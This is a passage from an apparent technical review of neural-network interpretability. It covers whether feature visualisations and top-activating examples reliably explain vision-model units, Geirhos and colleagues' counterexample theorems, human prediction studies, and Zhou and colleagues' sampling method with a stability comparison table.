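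The result for linear units with several inputs is more surprising. With two pixels, the units $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both reach their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), yet at (1, 1) the first outputs 1 and the second 0. This example depends on limiting the search only by the range of pixel values, with no penalty. In the earlier two-pixel example, $3x_1 + x_2$ with a penalty on bright pixels gave (3, 1), in proportion to the weights. Someone who knew the unit was linear could have recovered the whole function from that picture and its activation. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty can help in this way, so a prior sometimes adds information about a unit as well as hiding it.

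### How much the theorems matter in practice

The theorems are worst-case results, so they show that a misleading unit can exist but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often networks learn them. Answering that would require a much better theory of what training produces.

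The measure of error is also strict, because it is the error on the worst of all possible images. Most of those images resemble noise, so a decoder could fail the test and still predict well on nearly every photograph. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance with synthesised images. This is compatible with the theorems, because the participants were predicting particular units on selected photographs, and it is evidence that trained units are often less misleading than the theorems allow. But accuracy dropped sharply with less extreme photographs, which suggests that the problem is real, because a picture of the maximum is least informative about intermediate activations.

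Researchers rarely rely on one synthesised image. They also look at dataset examples, but the same argument applies if they use only the examples that activate a unit most strongly. Two units can have the same top five or ten photographs and respond differently to everything else.

Researchers can estimate how often a description correctly predicts a unit's activation by testing it on a random sample of photographs, whatever function the unit computes. Suppose they test 1,000 photographs and 950 predictions are close enough. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate on similar photographs is then about 93.6% to 96.4%. This is one reason why Cammarata's labelling of curve images at every level of activation is better evidence than a set of the strongest examples.

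The same point answers Tagade and Rumbelow's objection that test sets have the same weakness as visualisations, since two networks can agree on every test image and differ on a future one. The networks could differ on any single future image, but a random test set still supports an estimate of how often they will differ on similar images. A maximum supports no such estimate, because the search deliberately picks the most unusual point.

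Examining the weights avoids the problem, because the complete set of weights determines the unit's activation for every image. The theorems cover someone who sees only the extremes, so they don't apply to Cammarata and colleagues' reading of the curve detectors' weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and combining them with other methods.

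They also tested the theory's prediction that people should find simpler units easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started from photographs that strongly excited the unit and measured how much the direction of the gradient turned during the search. Units whose gradient turned less at the start were easier for people to predict, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's scores. The correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and a measure that compared the whole path with a straight line was essentially uncorrelated with the scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it gives only weak support for training networks with more linear units.

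### Whether an explanation is unique

In the one-pixel example, a single picture fits two units. A single unit or layer can also have several explanations that fit about equally well, as with the autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose trained on the same activations.

Zhou and colleagues sample images from the distribution $q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}$, where $p$ is the distribution of natural images. They prove that $q$ is closer to $p$ than any other distribution with the same average activation.

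This distribution also contains much more information than a maximum does. Rearranging the formula gives

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}$$

so anyone who knew $p$, $q$ and $\beta$ exactly could recover the unit's activation for every natural image, apart from the constant. For the two one-pixel units, suppose that every brightness is equally common and $\beta$ is 5. About 11% of the samples for the first unit would then be darker than 0.5, compared with 38% for the second. The maximum couldn't distinguish the units, but a moderate number of samples could.

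Choosing photographs with a threshold also gives a unique distribution, $p$ restricted to images above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues object that this biases the selection towards images that only just qualify. If 1,000 photographs have an activation above 3 and only 100 are above 4, 90% of the selection lies between 3 and 4.

Their second objection is that the selection changes abruptly. Raising the threshold from 3 to 3.1 gives some images a probability of zero, which can make the KL divergence between the old and new distributions infinite. With their distribution, a small change in the target always produces a small change in the result. They also prove that, when the two approaches have the same average activation, theirs is at least as close to natural images.

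An infinite divergence may overstate the instability, because a single lost image can cause it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran a test on artificial two-dimensional data using total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The table shows the distance from the original data and the effect of slightly raising the target.

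| Average activation | Change, threshold | Change, their method | Distance from data, threshold | Distance from data, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0168 | 0.0126 | 0.2030 | 0.1499 |
| 6 | 0.0319 | 0.0147 | 0.4183 | 0.3137 |
| 7 | 0.0346 | 0.0187 | 0.6198 | 0.5095 |

Their method is more stable at every level, but by this measure even the threshold's results change by less than 4 percentage points. The test has only two dimensions and a known distribution, so the size of the advantage could be quite different for photographs.

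The distribution is also unique only for a given $p$ and a given target activation, which the researcher chooses. Two diffusion models that approximate $p$ differently will generally produce different distributions for the same unit. Even when the distribution is unique, a viewer who sees four sampled images still has to decide what they have in common, so two people can explain the same unit differently.
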